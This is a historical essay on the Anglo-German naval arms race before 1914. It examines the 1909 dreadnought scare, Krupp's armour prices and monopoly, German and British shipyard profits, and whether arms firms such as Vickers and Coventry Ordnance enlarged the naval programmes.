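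Seligmann replies that the admirals said the same things in private. Sir Alfred Winsloe, the Fourth Sea Lord, forecast 17 or 21 German dreadnoughts in a letter to Jackson, a former colleague he had no reason to mislead. Slade recorded his own alarm in his diary. As late as January 1913, a confidential intelligence handbook stated as fact that *Oldenburg* and *Goeben* had been conditionally awarded to their builders in the autumn of 1908. McKenna had built his career on economy and put it at risk for these ships. Fisher is harder to judge because he changed his arguments to suit the occasion, but he had accepted cuts in earlier years and this time refused to settle for four ships.

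This convincingly answers the charge that the Admiralty made up the contracts, but it is less convincing about the forecasts. In April 1909 the Admiralty's confidential survey of foreign navies reported only that Germany had prepared to begin two ships promptly at the start of the financial year, which falls far short of the forecast of 21 dreadnoughts by 1912. McKenna had also accepted the need for a big programme in May 1908, before the reports arrived, so the reports cannot fully explain his conversion. The admirals probably believed what they said, but they had wanted more ships since at least December 1907 and had little incentive to question figures that supported their case. Morris's phrase is therefore quite fair as a description of the predictions about completed ships, but not of the evidence about contracts.

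### Who won the second four ships?

Even Lloyd George and Churchill were willing to build four dreadnoughts in 1909, and the German programme of 1908 was enough to justify those. The scare can therefore only have added the other four of the eight. The Admiralty got these into the estimates as a possibility, using Heath's reports and the threat of resignation. The Sea Lords had taken their position by 15 January, before Dawson's journey, Mulliner's interviews and the public campaign for eight ships.

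Ministers then alarmed the public themselves. Lee said that Asquith, the prime minister, had manufactured the anxiety he complained of. Grey answered that Asquith had been replying to a much more startling statement by Balfour. But McKenna had opened the debate, and a correspondent of The Spectator thought it hardly surprising that Balfour enlarged on the danger after such a speech. The speeches also helped the government with its own side. Labour members and Liberals who favoured disarmament had intended to vote against the increase, and Dominion reported that most of them wavered.

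Balfour and Lee made the figures worse and demanded that the government order all eight ships at once. Lee claimed to have checked "from absolute sources of information" that private yards could deliver the first four ships in two years and four months. He did not name these sources, but they were presumably shipbuilders, who would have welcomed the orders. He also complained that British armour makers had expanded at the government's request but had received orders for only a sixth of their capacity in two years. Rieser (2019), in *The German Naval Menace*, puts much of the blame for such misunderstandings on the press. Newspapers spread the fear in 1909, but the Admiralty made the original mistake about completion dates.

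By July the original reason for the contingent ships was much weaker, because Grey had publicly accepted the German explanation. McKenna now gave the Commons a different reason, that Italy and Austria had each begun a programme of four dreadnoughts and Italy had already laid down its first (Hansard, *shipbuilding naval policy*). He discussed German building only when another member asked about it, and then said that Germany had started one ship early and had laid down 11 large ships in three years to Britain's eight. The Italian and Austrian programmes were real, but after the spring's agitation ministers would have found it very hard to drop the four contingent ships even without them. The opposition and the press probably had their greatest effect by making it politically dangerous to leave the ships unbuilt.

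Dawson may also have mattered more in July than in March. In June an Admiralty paper for the cabinet concluded that Germany was making armour and armaments "on a great scale", based on evidence that included his report of Krupp's nickel purchases. Ministers were therefore relying partly on a contractor when they decided whether to order ships that contractors would help to build, though this does not mean that Vickers caused the scare.

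The Commons approved the four ships by 290 votes to 98. Grey had said in March that ordering them early might allow the government to do without some ships the following year, though he refused to promise it. The 1910–11 programme contained five more dreadnoughts.

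## Did Krupp and the German shipyards drive the fleet programme?

The two early contracts that alarmed the British Admiralty in 1908 went to German yards that were short of work. Two historians who have worked through the Navy Office's files nevertheless disagree with critics of the arms trade, who thought that "merchants of death", led by Krupp, drove the arms race. Weir concludes that the office usually enforced its will on industry, and Michael Epkenhans, in *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933*, finds that private firms had no influence on German armaments policy. Their case is stronger on the number of ships than on prices, because the navy could buy heavy armour from only two German firms, which were partners.

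### Why Krupp had no rival in armour

Germany bought its armour in Britain until 1876, and then mostly from the Dillingen works in the Saar. In 1890 the Navy Office itself invited Krupp to make plate. Three years later Krupp bought Gruson, a Magdeburg firm, and allied itself with Dillingen. By 1894 the partners had perfected a nickel-steel plate that gave a ship the same protection with little more than half the metal. It cost about 2,300 marks (£113) a ton, against 1,500 for the older plate. Weir doubts that the navy saved money by switching, but by his own figures the same protection cost about a fifth less.

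Other firms had good reasons not to make heavy armour. The state was the only buyer, its orders rose and fell with politics, and a beginner needed expensive plant and skills that took years to learn. In the 1880s, as Epkenhans points out, large Ruhr steel companies had refused to supply even ordinary shipbuilding steel, because the navy ordered too little to justify converting their works. Tirpitz then strengthened the monopoly because he feared that a new supplier's mistakes would delay his ships. In 1899 his office turned down the Schichau yard's offer to make naval guns with the navy's help.

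The navy helped Krupp stay ahead. Its attaché in Washington regularly sent the firm the results of American armour and gunnery trials. According to Weir, other German firms did not get these results. At the same time, officials were looking for a competitor to Krupp.

Epkenhans puts armour and guns at almost 60 per cent of the cost of building a ship, while Weir says nearly a third. The higher figure looks more likely for the later ships, because Weir also reports that the first payment for the battleship *Kaiserin*'s guns was 17 per cent of her total cost, excluding armour.

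### What the navy paid for armour

In February 1900, weeks after Krupp had stopped paying the Navy League, liberal newspapers accused Krupp and Dillingen of making 176 million marks in profit from state armour contracts. Weir thinks most of these stories came from the News Office. Tirpitz gave the Reichstag's budget committee Krupp's explanations, such as costly technology and higher wages, but he openly supported calls for a competitor. Friedrich Alfred Krupp hinted to the navy that he might close his armour plant, and told the Treasury that the firm was his and he would charge what he liked. In May he complained to the Kaiser, who urged Tirpitz to calm things down.

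In 1901 a Reichstag committee put the excess cost of armour at 3 million marks a year. That March the left-liberal *Freisinnige Zeitung* calculated that Germany was paying about 400 marks a ton more for armour than the United States. The navy estimated the same year that five battleships and a cruiser needed 7,353 tons. If this was roughly a year's supply, an extra 400 marks a ton comes to 2.9 million marks, so the newspaper and the committee were probably making the same comparison. Krupp replied that the true gap was 222 marks a ton, which would reduce the excess to 1.6 million.

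Weir also accepts the contemporary charge that Krupp sold armour plate to the American navy for less than it charged the German navy. Epkenhans calls this a widespread legend. He argues that the American navy would not have ordered its armour from Essen, and that Krupp earned its money abroad by licensing its armour-making process, which brought in an average of about a million marks a year until 1910. If he is right, Krupp was not favouring foreign buyers, but German taxpayers still paid more than American ones for similar plate.

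Tirpitz had leverage over Krupp because the Navy Office decided which yards built battleships, and Krupp had taken over the Germania shipyard in Kiel in 1896. While they were negotiating an armour contract in the summer of 1901, Tirpitz offered Germania a battleship to build if Krupp would apply the new, lower price to plates already on order. His construction department expected this to save about 1.5 million marks that year. The contract promised Krupp a fixed quantity of orders, and the price fell to 1,900 marks a ton.

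Germania got a battleship order in 1901, for the *Braunschweig*, though Weir attributes it mainly to the yard's payment terms and building schedule. In December Tirpitz gave the yard another battleship, which he had meant for the state dockyard at Wilhelmshaven. He wanted to relieve unemployment in Kiel and teach the dockyard to economise, and he thought it useful for Krupp to owe him a favour. The naval law already provided for both ships, so Germany would have had the same number of battleships without the bargain. The bargain did change the price of the armour and perhaps the choice of shipbuilder.

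| Date | Marks a ton | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2,320 | Only Krupp and Dillingen make the best plate |
| 1901 | 1,900 | Contract for a fixed quantity |
| 1905 | 1,780 | The American firm Midvale has cut its price to 1,650 and is selling in Italy |
| Late 1906 | 1,750 | The Navy Office asks Midvale for samples and the steelmaker Thyssen to compete |
| August 1907 | 1,600 | Krupp and Dillingen want a contract until 1915 |
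| Early 1909 | 1,550 | Reichstag deputies attack the monopoly |

The prices come from Weir and Epkenhans. Tirpitz claimed in 1909 that he had cut the price by 30 per cent in seven years, which is true only if the starting point is the price before the 1901 contract. From that contract until 1909 the price fell by 18 per cent, and American steelmakers probably deserve more of the credit for that than he does. Although he could not depend on a foreign supplier in wartime, he could use one to frighten Krupp. In November 1906 he asked the American firm Midvale, whose price had recently been as low as 1,450 marks, for samples.

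Krupp still made large profits on armour. Epkenhans finds that the firm's gross profit before 1914 averaged about 60 per cent on plate and 30 per cent on guns. The profit on guns drew less complaint because calibres kept growing and each new gun was a technical risk. Matthias Erzberger, a Centre deputy who had criticised Krupp for years, concluded in 1914 that its prices for naval guns were fair.

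### Why the state did not make its own plate

Thyssen had money and knew steel, but it wanted the navy to carry most of the risk. In January 1910 it asked for at least a third of all naval armour contracts for ten years. It proposed to keep its price low until 1915 and then charge whatever Krupp and Dillingen did, and it refused to bear any increase in the cost of wages or materials. Tirpitz's heads of construction, administration and budget all advised him to stay with the existing suppliers. Thyssen gave up in 1911, after its first tests showed how difficult the work was. Rheinmetall, a Düsseldorf arms firm, delivered an 8.8-centimetre naval gun in 1910 with a lot of help from the navy. But light guns made up only 3 per cent of the navy's spending on armament, Epkenhans notes, so this barely affected Krupp's position.

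Count Oppersdorff, a Reichstag deputy, suggested a state armour factory or a partnership between the state and a private firm. The construction chief, Rollmann, thought a state factory might need ten years before it could compete with Krupp. Dahnhardt, who ran the budget department, argued that a partnership would give the navy all the usual trouble with contractors without the control that made a state factory attractive.

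A 1913 estimate put the cost of a state armour works at 35 million marks and that of a heavy gun works at 100 million. Even if the armour works had saved the 3 million marks a year that the Reichstag committee complained of in 1901, it would have taken almost twelve years to pay for itself, and Krupp had cut its price by a third since then. The navy was buying more armour by 1913, which would have shortened that period somewhat. But each price cut that Tirpitz and the Americans obtained made it harder to justify replacing Krupp.

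The Reichstag tried again in June 1913, soon after a bribery scandal involving Krupp, and passed a resolution asking the army and navy to give their orders to state works where possible. Epkenhans finds that neither service wanted this, because money was short and they did not want to lose the private firms' capacity and knowledge.

### How the navy controlled its other suppliers

A firm could work on a warship only if it was on the Navy Office's list of suppliers. To get on the list, it had to open its factory to inspection and submit samples for testing at its own expense. An inspector in every yard reported on costs and weights. The navy paid subcontractors through the shipyards and held back their part of the instalment if the inspector was dissatisfied. The Navy Office also watched for new monopolies. In 1897, when one Düsseldorf company was beginning to dominate the supply of boiler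 pipes, the Navy Office encouraged two others, Mannesmann and Phoenix, and got lower and steadier prices.

These rules could be hard on a small contractor. In 1904 Bruno Koch's Stettin firm extended the state dockyard at Danzig and used more piles than the contract allowed. The dockyard refused to pay the extra 3,300 marks because Koch had not first obtained permission from Berlin. He sued, saying he was fighting a system and not a person. His firm went bankrupt before 1914 with the case still unsettled.

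A year before that dispute began, strengthening the gun turrets that Krupp had supplied for the battleship *Preussen* had cost an extra 41,282 marks. Krupp paid none of it, because the navy had no other supplier. Weir gives many other cases of late or faulty deliveries from Essen. In 1908 the director of Schichau told two visiting Reichstag deputies that he could finish a large warship in 22 months if Krupp delivered the armour on time. Weir's conclusion that the navy usually enforced its will therefore fits the great majority of its suppliers, but fits Krupp, the most important, much less well.

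### How much Krupp needed the fleet

Krupp could bargain hard partly because it had so much other business. According to Epkenhans, arms rarely made up more than 40 per cent of its annual turnover. In 1914, at the height of the arms race, they accounted for just under 40 per cent. That year 16,300 of the firm's 82,500 workers made arms, and the rest made steel and other civilian goods.

The naval laws shifted Krupp's arms business from exports towards the German navy. Before 1900 it exported almost 80 per cent of the weapons it made. Later, naval guns for Germany became its largest line of arms, with exports second. Without the fleet, Krupp would have lost a great deal of profit, but it would hardly have collapsed.

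German heavy industry as a whole depended on ships even less. According to Epkenhans, shipbuilding used about 4 per cent of German steel output in 1910, compared with almost 30 per cent in Britain. These figures include merchant ships, so the battle fleet alone could never have kept the Ruhr's steelworks busy.

### How the shipyards came to depend on warships

The shipyards were much more vulnerable, and Tirpitz was partly responsible. Early in 1899 he told Hamburg's representative in Berlin that German yards should build a third more ships than the country needed. The yards would supply Scandinavia, Russia and parts of Asia, with England as their only competitor. They would have had to expand by two thirds to do this. Tirpitz visited yards, promoted them in the press and appointed a commission to study how they could grow. The owners were easy to persuade. In February 1900 the chairman of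 Blohm & Voss said openly that naval orders offered steady work whatever happened to trade.

Between 1900 and 1913 the share capital of German shipbuilding companies rose from 59 million to 114 million marks, and the number of workers in private yards from 42,000 to 72,500. Germany had 43 building slips longer than 100 metres in 1899 and 84 by 1913, and the number longer than 200 metres rose from three to twenty. The Vulcan company of Stettin began a second yard in Hamburg in 1905 at a cost of 30 million marks, and AG Weser built an entirely new one in Bremen.

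The directors of Blohm & Voss admitted in 1904 that German yards had expanded far ahead of demand. German shipowners still had about a quarter of their ships built in Britain, where prices were lower. Exports, which Tirpitz had hoped to increase, fell from 15.2 per cent of the merchant tonnage built in 1898 to 5.2 per cent in 1905. Even so, the navy's yearbook, *Nauticus*, told the yards in 1904 to aim for a bigger share of the world market.

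Warships became the obvious way to fill the gap. Warships delivered between 1900 and 1905 were worth about 730 marks a ton, compared with 290 marks for merchant ships, so they made up 14 per cent of the tonnage but 29 per cent of the value. Their share of the value was far higher at some yards, such as Weser, which delivered warships worth 23 million marks in those years and merchant ships worth only 8 million.

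In 1907 a financial crisis spread from the United States, world trade shrank, and shipowners stopped ordering ships. Blohm & Voss won no contracts for new merchant ships in 1907–08. Weser's output fell by more than two thirds between 1907 and 1910, and in 1908 its shareholders had to pay in another 40 per cent of the face value of their shares. The Howaldt yard in Kiel survived only because Eduard von Capelle, one of Tirpitz's closest colleagues, personally assured a Berlin banker that the yard had a good chance of an order for a large warship.

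The Navy Office could not easily let a big yard fail. Tirpitz had justified the fleet as a protector of German trade and shipping, and a bankruptcy would have embarrassed him in the Reichstag. He also wanted enough yards to keep prices down. In 1909 he complained that the navy could not give so many giant yards enough work, and he blamed their owners for speculating without mentioning that he had strongly encouraged them.

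### Profits in the boom and afterwards

The yards did very well around 1900. The average dividend of the shipbuilding companies rose from 7.9 per cent in 1898 to 11 per cent in 1901. It then fell to 6.4 per cent in 1906 and 3.5 per cent in 1909, and recovered only to 5.1 per cent by 1912. The yards that built large warships did worse than average, and by 1912 Blohm & Voss was the only one of them still paying a dividend.

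Battleships followed the same pattern, with the yards making profits of 4 to 18 per cent from 1898 to 1906, according to Epkenhans, but losing money on many later contracts. Germania lost 700,000 marks on the battleship *Prinzregent Luitpold*, and Blohm & Voss lost 2.2 million on the battle cruisers *Seydlitz* and *Derfflinger*. Smaller vessels were safer for the yards. Only three competed for torpedo boats, and Germania made between 2 and 17 per cent on those and 30 per cent on submarines.

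Competition explains most of the difference. Tirpitz feared a cartel of shipbuilders, so he allowed Weser to build large warships from 1904 and Howaldt from 1908. He also threatened to give orders to the state dockyards, even though they usually charged more. In 1909 Vulcan publicly called Weser's price for a warship ruinous, but a year later it submitted a lower bid.

The navy was short of money in these years because every new class of battleship was bigger and more expensive. Cheap hulls helped it pay for the ships. The yards may therefore have helped Tirpitz's programme more by losing money on his ships than by asking him for more of them. The cartel he feared did form shortly before the war, after long negotiations.

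### What the yards' lobbying achieved

The yards wrote to the Navy Office constantly, and some went over its head. In 1903 the governor of Pomerania asked the chancellor to help Vulcan, and several firms appealed directly to the Kaiser. This occasionally worked. In 1911 Tirpitz wanted competitive bids for the *Derfflinger*, partly to stop Blohm & Voss from charging too much, but the Kaiser ordered him to give that yard the contract. Blohm & Voss may have asked for this favour, but it benefited little, since the *Derfflinger* was one of the two ships on which it lost 2.2 million marks.

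Former admirals were less useful to the shipyards than critics of the arms trade supposed. Baron von Bodenhausen, who represented Blohm & Voss in Berlin, tried in vain between 1911 and 1914 to get it another naval order. Admiral von Ahlefeld had been close to Tirpitz before he joined Weser. In 1910 the head of the construction department told him what Weser's competitors were charging for a light cruiser. This was a real advantage, but Weser won the contract only after it lowered its price to match the lowest bid. In 1911 Hermann Paasche, a Reichstag deputy and the chairman of Howaldt, asked for a large order. Tirpitz answered that the yard would have to find other customers because the navy was going to build fewer ships.

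Tirpitz helped yards in trouble when it suited him. In 1912 Schichau received the order for a battle cruiser, the *Lützow*, partly because Danzig was isolated and partly because Tirpitz did not want Blohm & Voss to have a monopoly. In 1913 Howaldt received an order for a large warship. The order saved the yard from collapse, and Tirpitz hoped it would also break up the cartel. Both ships were already part of the programme, and the early promise to Schichau in 1908 did not add to the total either.

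### Did the firms add any ships?

The yards asked for a larger programme. In 1905–06 they supported an unsuccessful campaign to build more than three large ships a year. The Reichstag raised the rate to four in 1908, but it did so before the slump was at its worst, and Tirpitz had his own reasons for wanting the change.

A better test came in the spring of 1910, when the yards were desperate and Vulcan had sent in several petitions. Tirpitz proposed to the Kaiser that he would press German shipowners to order at home, do more to help the yards win foreign contracts and reduce building in the state dockyards. These measures were unlikely to help much, since private yards were already building almost 90 per cent of the warships. Ordering ships ahead of the programme would have helped far more, but Tirpitz did not propose it. It would have alarmed Britain again, and the government had just failed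 to raise the taxes it wanted. If the yards had been able to dictate the programme, they would surely have done so then.

Weir relied mainly on the navy's own records because most of the private firms' archives were destroyed in the Second World War. Those records are bound to show officials making the decisions. But Epkenhans also used the papers of Krupp and Blohm & Voss and reached much the same view, so the bias is probably not serious.

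Some German officers suspected that industry had been in charge of the fleet programme. In September 1918 Vice-Admiral Paul Behncke wrote in his diary that people said Tirpitz had been "in the hands of big industry". He thought Tirpitz had perhaps turned too often to Krupp, Thyssen and other magnates, who always expected something in return. Behncke was repeating gossip, and he had a grudge because pressure from industrialists had just forced him out as head of the Navy Office.

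The yards' weakness even slowed the building of the fleet. The Kaiser kept asking why German yards built more slowly than British ones. In February 1911 Tirpitz told him that British yards had plenty of orders and wanted to clear their slips for the next ship, while many German slips stood empty. A German yard that finished early would only have to discharge its men sooner. Tirpitz said that to speed up building he would have to guarantee regular orders, but there was enough work to do that for three yards at most, and the others would have to give up.

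The firms' needs may have mattered more as an obstacle to halting construction. In 1913 and 1914 Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", in which neither Britain nor Germany would start new battleships for a year. Tirpitz refused mainly because he feared that any pause would undermine the naval law. He also considered the yards' need for work, though he would almost certainly have refused without that concern. But a minister who wanted to accept would have had to explain what work half a dozen large yards, most of them already paying no dividend, would do during that year.

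## What did Vickers, Armstrong and their rivals gain, and how?

British shipyards, like German ones, made disappointing profits on many of the large warships they built in the last years before the war. The two biggest British arms firms did much better. According to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, net profits between 1908 and 1913 roughly trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong Whitworth. Both firms built hulls, but they also sold the navy things that hardly any other British firms could make.

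### How the navy bought a battleship

The Admiralty usually ordered a battleship's hull and engines separately from its armour, and it supplied the armour, guns and gun mountings to the shipbuilder free of charge. Peebles (1986), in *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939*, traces the separate armour orders to a shortage in the early 1890s, when the Admiralty wanted to send the available plate to the ships that needed it most. A firm that made its own armour and guns therefore had little advantage in bidding for a British hull. It benefited more abroad, where customers often preferred to order a complete ship from one seller.

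In principle the lowest satisfactory tender won. The War Office kept a list of approved firms and invited bids for guns and munitions on behalf of both services, until the Admiralty took over the naval contracts after 1909. Competition varied by product. According to *Battleships and Dividends* (Marchisio, 2012), Britain had more than thirty large shipbuilders, though far fewer could build a dreadnought. By 1902 five firms could make about 50,000 tons of armour a year, compared with 8,000 tons from two firms in 1888. For the heaviest gun mountings, the Admiralty depended on Armstrong and Vickers. The state arsenal at Woolwich had received only 10.7 per cent of the Admiralty's mounting orders in 1899–1900.

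Portsmouth and Devonport were the only state dockyards that could build dreadnoughts, and together they started two a year from 1906–07 to 1909–10. When the programme grew from two ships to eight in 1909–10, the private yards' share rose from none to six. Because every ship beyond the first two went to private yards, their owners had a much stronger interest in a large programme than their average share of the work would suggest.

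Orders for naval guns and munitions followed a similar pattern:

| Financial year | State ordnance factories, £m | The trade, £m | Trade's share, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–02 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 54.1 |
| 1907–08 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| 1909–10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 40.9 |
| 1910–11 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 51.9 |
| 1911–12 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 63.8 |
| 1912–13 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| 1913–14 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 77.6 |

These figures, which Lloyd-Jones and Lewis take from War Office reports, probably leave out much of the work on mountings. Peebles gives an estimate of about £1.8 million for mountings alone in 1907–08, a year for which the table's total is only £2.0 million. The trend is still clear, because the state factories lost nothing and the trade took £4.3 million of the £4.5 million increase after 1909–10. More than half of the trade's gain came in the final year.

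The private firms' gains can be explained without influence. The state factories' naval orders stayed between £1.1 million and £1.8 million for fifteen years, so private firms had to absorb any surge. They had done the same with army orders during the Boer War, when their share reached 82 per cent.

### Why the Admiralty preferred two firms

In 1906 the Admiralty wanted to concentrate its private gun contracts on Armstrong and Vickers. The War Office's contracts department objected that "free competition should determine the award of contracts", and pointed out that the new Coventry Ordnance Works was already making guns for the army. The Treasury settled the dispute by ruling that the Admiralty should invite Coventry to tender for every calibre, because this would lower prices and make supplies safer in an emergency.

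Lloyd-Jones and Lewis attribute the Admiralty's preference to long ties of loyalty and trust. Marchisio thinks the Admiralty wanted another gunmaker and encouraged Coventry. The quarrel of 1906 fits the first view better, although the surviving account comes from the War Office, one of the parties. The Admiralty also had a practical reason for caution, since a battleship was useless until its gun mountings worked. In 1907 the Admiralty and the War Office both struck Cammell Laird, one of Coventry's owners, off their lists after an inspector doubted the quality of its armour and other products.

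The two favoured firms worked to keep their position. In 1902 they agreed to exchange designs for British work without charging each other royalties, according to Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms?*, which draws on the business historian Clive Trebilcock. *Selling Armaments in Britain 1901–1918* (2023) records that they also negotiated jointly with the government over the royalties it owed them. In 1903 Andrew Noble of Armstrong complained to the Admiralty that it was raising up rivals "at our expense" by letting them use designs his firm had paid to develop. In 1910 a War Office report mentioned a suspicion that Coventry's competitors had quoted "cutting rates" for field artillery to keep it out of the business. If they did, the army got cheap guns for a while but risked having fewer suppliers later.

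### Officers and directors

Firms hired naval officers for their technical knowledge and their contacts. Trevor Dawson had spent four years as an experimental officer at Woolwich before he left the navy for Vickers, so he understood what the services wanted from a gun. Hadfields, a Sheffield steel and munitions company, put Admiral Sir Archibald Douglas on its board in 1907, and he helped it win Admiralty contracts over the next three years.

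Armstrong's best-known recruit was Admiral Sir Charles Ottley. He had run naval intelligence from 1906 to 1908 and then served as secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on strategy. Few men knew more about British war planning. But he joined Armstrong only in 1913, so his work for the firm cannot explain the naval programmes of 1909 to 1912.

Reginald Bacon's move to the Coventry Ordnance Works, where he became managing director in 1909, was more awkward for the Admiralty. He had helped to design the *Dreadnought*, served as her captain and then become Director of Naval Ordnance, the officer responsible for the navy's guns. Fisher, who thought him the cleverest officer in the navy, complained to McKenna that "it's very unpleasant our officers being seduced".

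William Beardmore, a Glasgow steelmaker in which Vickers held a half share, appealed to a politician instead. Beardmore had built a huge new yard at Dalmuir on the Clyde for £923,036, according to Peebles. In the autumn of 1906 the Admiralty asked the firm to quote for battleship hulls but not for engines. One of Beardmore's directors, the Marquess of Graham, had been private secretary to a Conservative Chancellor of the Exchequer. He wrote privately to the First Lord, Lord Tweedmouth, that the firm had "sunk an enormous amount of capital" in Dalmuir and deserved some encouragement. The Admiralty let Beardmore tender for engines too. This helped little at first, because Dalmuir won no other warship order until the 1908–09 programme.

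The yard lost money even with a full order book. It made trading losses of £170,927 in 1912 and £163,347 in 1913, and was still losing money in 1914, when it had two battleships and three light cruisers under construction. A neighbour, the London & Glasgow company, spent £117,631 between 1909 and 1911 preparing to build dreadnoughts. It never received an order for one, and early in 1912 its directors advised the shareholders to sell to Harland & Wolff, the Belfast shipbuilders.

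### The Coventry Ordnance Works

The Coventry works best shows how far contacts and orders could take a firm. John Brown owned half of it, and Cammell Laird and Fairfield owned a quarter each. The three shipbuilders planned to spend about £200,000 on a works that could make the guns and mountings for one battleship a year. They probably had foreign navies in mind as well as the Admiralty, since a yard that had to buy its guns from a competitor was badly placed to offer a complete ship.

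The timing was poor, because naval spending was falling. Despite the Treasury's ruling, Coventry received no Admiralty orders for heavy mountings until 1909, and Peebles dates the firm's first major contracts to 1910. Foreign governments were reluctant to buy from a firm that its own government did not trust. In January 1909 the directors blamed the lack of British orders for frustrating an Italian contract. They argued that the government ought to support them because competition from Coventry was lowering the prices the government paid.

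Bacon replaced Mulliner later that year. In November Charles Ellis, who represented John Brown on the Coventry board, complained that drawings for 12-inch mountings had been sitting at the Admiralty with no sign of approval. He was sure Bacon would take the matter up personally. Within a month the Admiralty had approved several of the drawings.

This is good evidence that a well-connected manager could speed things up. But the Admiralty had just committed itself to eight dreadnoughts and needed mountings for them, so it had its own reasons to hurry. Coventry's order book grew very quickly from then on, and so, after a brief improvement in 1910, did its losses:

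| Year | Admiralty work in hand around the end of the year, £ | Loss for the year, £ |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 83,332 | 54,600 |
| 1909 | 428,413 | 89,200 |
| 1910 | 537,183 | 59,900 |
| 1911 | 1,117,333 | 187,200 |

In November 1910 Bacon reported that about 90 per cent of the machines were busy on government work, with a considerable night shift, so a shortage of work cannot explain the 1911 loss. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame inefficient production and describe Bacon as a poor businessman whose authoritarian manner annoyed the other managers. Marchisio stresses the cost of the plant and the lack of early orders, which fits 1908 better than 1911.

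In 1912 Coventry's bankers cut its overdraft limit from £200,000 to £50,000, and the three owners had to put in £150,000 between them. Marchisio puts the firm's losses from 1910 to 1913 at £432,263, which would bring the total since 1908 to about £576,000. It made its first profit, £58,441, in 1914. By that summer Fairfield alone had £516,609 tied up in the business. If the other owners had contributed in proportion to their shares, the three had invested about £2 million, ten times the original estimate for the works.

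Bacon's contacts helped with approvals, and the larger naval programme filled the workshops. Neither made the guns and mountings any cheaper to produce.

### How profitable were warships?

Warships had been very profitable for the Clyde yards around the turn of the century. Scott's of Greenock made a profit of £152,039 on the armoured cruiser *Argyll*, for which the Admiralty paid it £622,262. Between 1899 and 1906 Fairfield made four times as much profit on naval work as on merchant ships, and John Brown's Clydebank yard more than three times as much.

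Peebles calls the years before 1914 a "profitless boom". After paying for labour and materials, Clydebank had an average of 25.4 per cent of the price left for overheads and profit on warships finished between 1905 and 1910, and 17.7 per cent on those finished between 1910 and 1915. The trend at Fairfield was almost identical, and the company paid no dividend on its ordinary shares for the last three years before the war. Naval work was still the best these yards could get, as Clydebank's margin on merchant ships fell from 13.4 to 4.6 per cent over the same period.

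The Admiralty probably paid most generously when it did not ask for tenders. In 1905 it chose the builders of its first three battlecruisers without them. Clydebank and Fairfield each earned over £90,000 more on these ships than on *Australia* and *New Zealand*, the battlecruisers they built a few years later. Rising wages and material prices explain part of the difference, so competition does not account for all of it.

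Historians disagree about whether naval work made shipbuilders unusually rich. According to Marchisio, C. More found that Fairfield earned significantly more on military contracts than on merchant ships, while A. J. Arnold found that the main naval builders' average profits were not exceptional. In *Riches beyond the dreams of avarice*, Arnold also argues that the belief in very high profits rested on limited evidence. Both findings could be right, because warships could be much more profitable than liners without making a yard unusually profitable overall, especially if it lost money on the liners.

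Vickers made large profits on submarines. Early in the twentieth century it acquired the British rights to an American design, and the Admiralty gave it a virtual monopoly in return for a promise not to sell submarines to anyone else. A boat cost about £41,000 and brought Vickers a return of nearly 50 per cent on its costs. Marchisio cites Trebilcock's estimate that the firm made £1.25 million on submarines between 1902 and 1914. The monopoly ended in 1911, after late deliveries and criticism of the designs. Scott's then lost £11,623 on its first submarine, which it built to an Italian design.

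The growth in profits at Vickers and Armstrong after 1908 looks less dramatic over a longer period. That year came at the end of a slump in which Armstrong had cut more than 8,000 jobs. Both firms paid their shareholders 20 per cent in 1899 and 1900, but only 10 to 12.5 per cent a year from 1908 to 1913. Dividends are a rough guide to profits, because the firms were also investing heavily. By about 1912 Armstrong expected its new shipyard at Walker, east of Newcastle, to cost £820,000.

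### A naval-industrial complex?

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis base their case for a British naval-industrial complex on the Admiralty's close collaboration with a small group of contractors, which grew to include Coventry and others. They see little evidence of a wider military-industrial complex, since the army had much less money to spend. They also conclude that the arrangement did not lead to profiteering and that it supplied the ships Britain needed to outbuild Germany.

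Coventry's losses support Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, and so do the troubles at Vickers' shipyard in Barrow. An internal report of 1912 complained of poor discipline there and found that people had misrepresented the progress of ships. These firms clearly did not make easy money on every contract. But a supplier that loses money can still be expensive, and weak competition may be one reason it is badly run. To rule out profiteering, Lloyd-Jones and Lewis would need to compare what the Admiralty paid with what the work cost, but they rely mainly on the firms' mixed results. Vickers' return on submarines is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

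There is also some evidence of price-fixing. In April 1896 Armstrong's board decided to find out "unofficially" whether it and Whitworth, a Manchester gunmaker, could quote roughly the same price for the 12-inch mountings of new battleships. The decision doesn't show whether Whitworth agreed, and Armstrong took Whitworth over the following year. Marchisio describes later agreements between Armstrong and Vickers, but these concerned foreign orders. At home, the Admiralty itself sometimes limited competition. Peebles mentions semi-official arrangements in the 1890s for sharing out armour orders among the makers, which would have kept several works open but given them little reason to cut prices.

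In January 1911 *The Economist* warned that officials were taking control of the naval estimates from ministers, and that this meant "the increased power of private interests to control public expenditure". The claim about officials had some force, since two years earlier the Sea Lords had threatened to resign unless ministers gave them more ships. But it does not follow that private interests had gained power. Admirals could overrule ministers who wanted to save money for reasons of their own, and contractors would profit from the extra ships whether or not they had asked for them.

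### Did the firms enlarge the programme?

The firms mostly influenced who received contracts and on what terms. Graham asked for permission to tender, Ellis wanted drawings approved, and Noble wanted rivals kept away from his designs. None of them was asking the Admiralty to build another battleship. Coventry and Dalmuir filled with orders after the 1909 programme, when almost any firm that could build a large warship had a chance of work.

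Ministers could order eight dreadnoughts in a year only because private firms had built the slips and workshops. The royal dockyards could not have started that many. Limits on private capacity could also hold the programme back. In the summer of 1912 Rear-Admiral Troubridge, the chief of the Admiralty's war staff, wanted enough ships for the Mediterranean as well as home waters. He warned that the shortage of gun-mounting capacity made this impossible unless British yards stopped building for foreigners or the navy bought the foreigners' ships. The Admiralty may have made the shortage worse by giving Coventry so little work before 1909.

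The best evidence that the firms gained an extra ship comes from the small programme of 1908–09. In a report of 3 December 1907, which Peebles quotes, the Admiralty conceded that Britain's lead in battleships "might justify the omission of the solitary battleship proposed". It asked for the ship anyway, because it expected a large programme in 1909–10 and thought it would be "disastrous" to let the armour works and gun-mounting shops stand idle until then. The cabinet reluctantly agreed.

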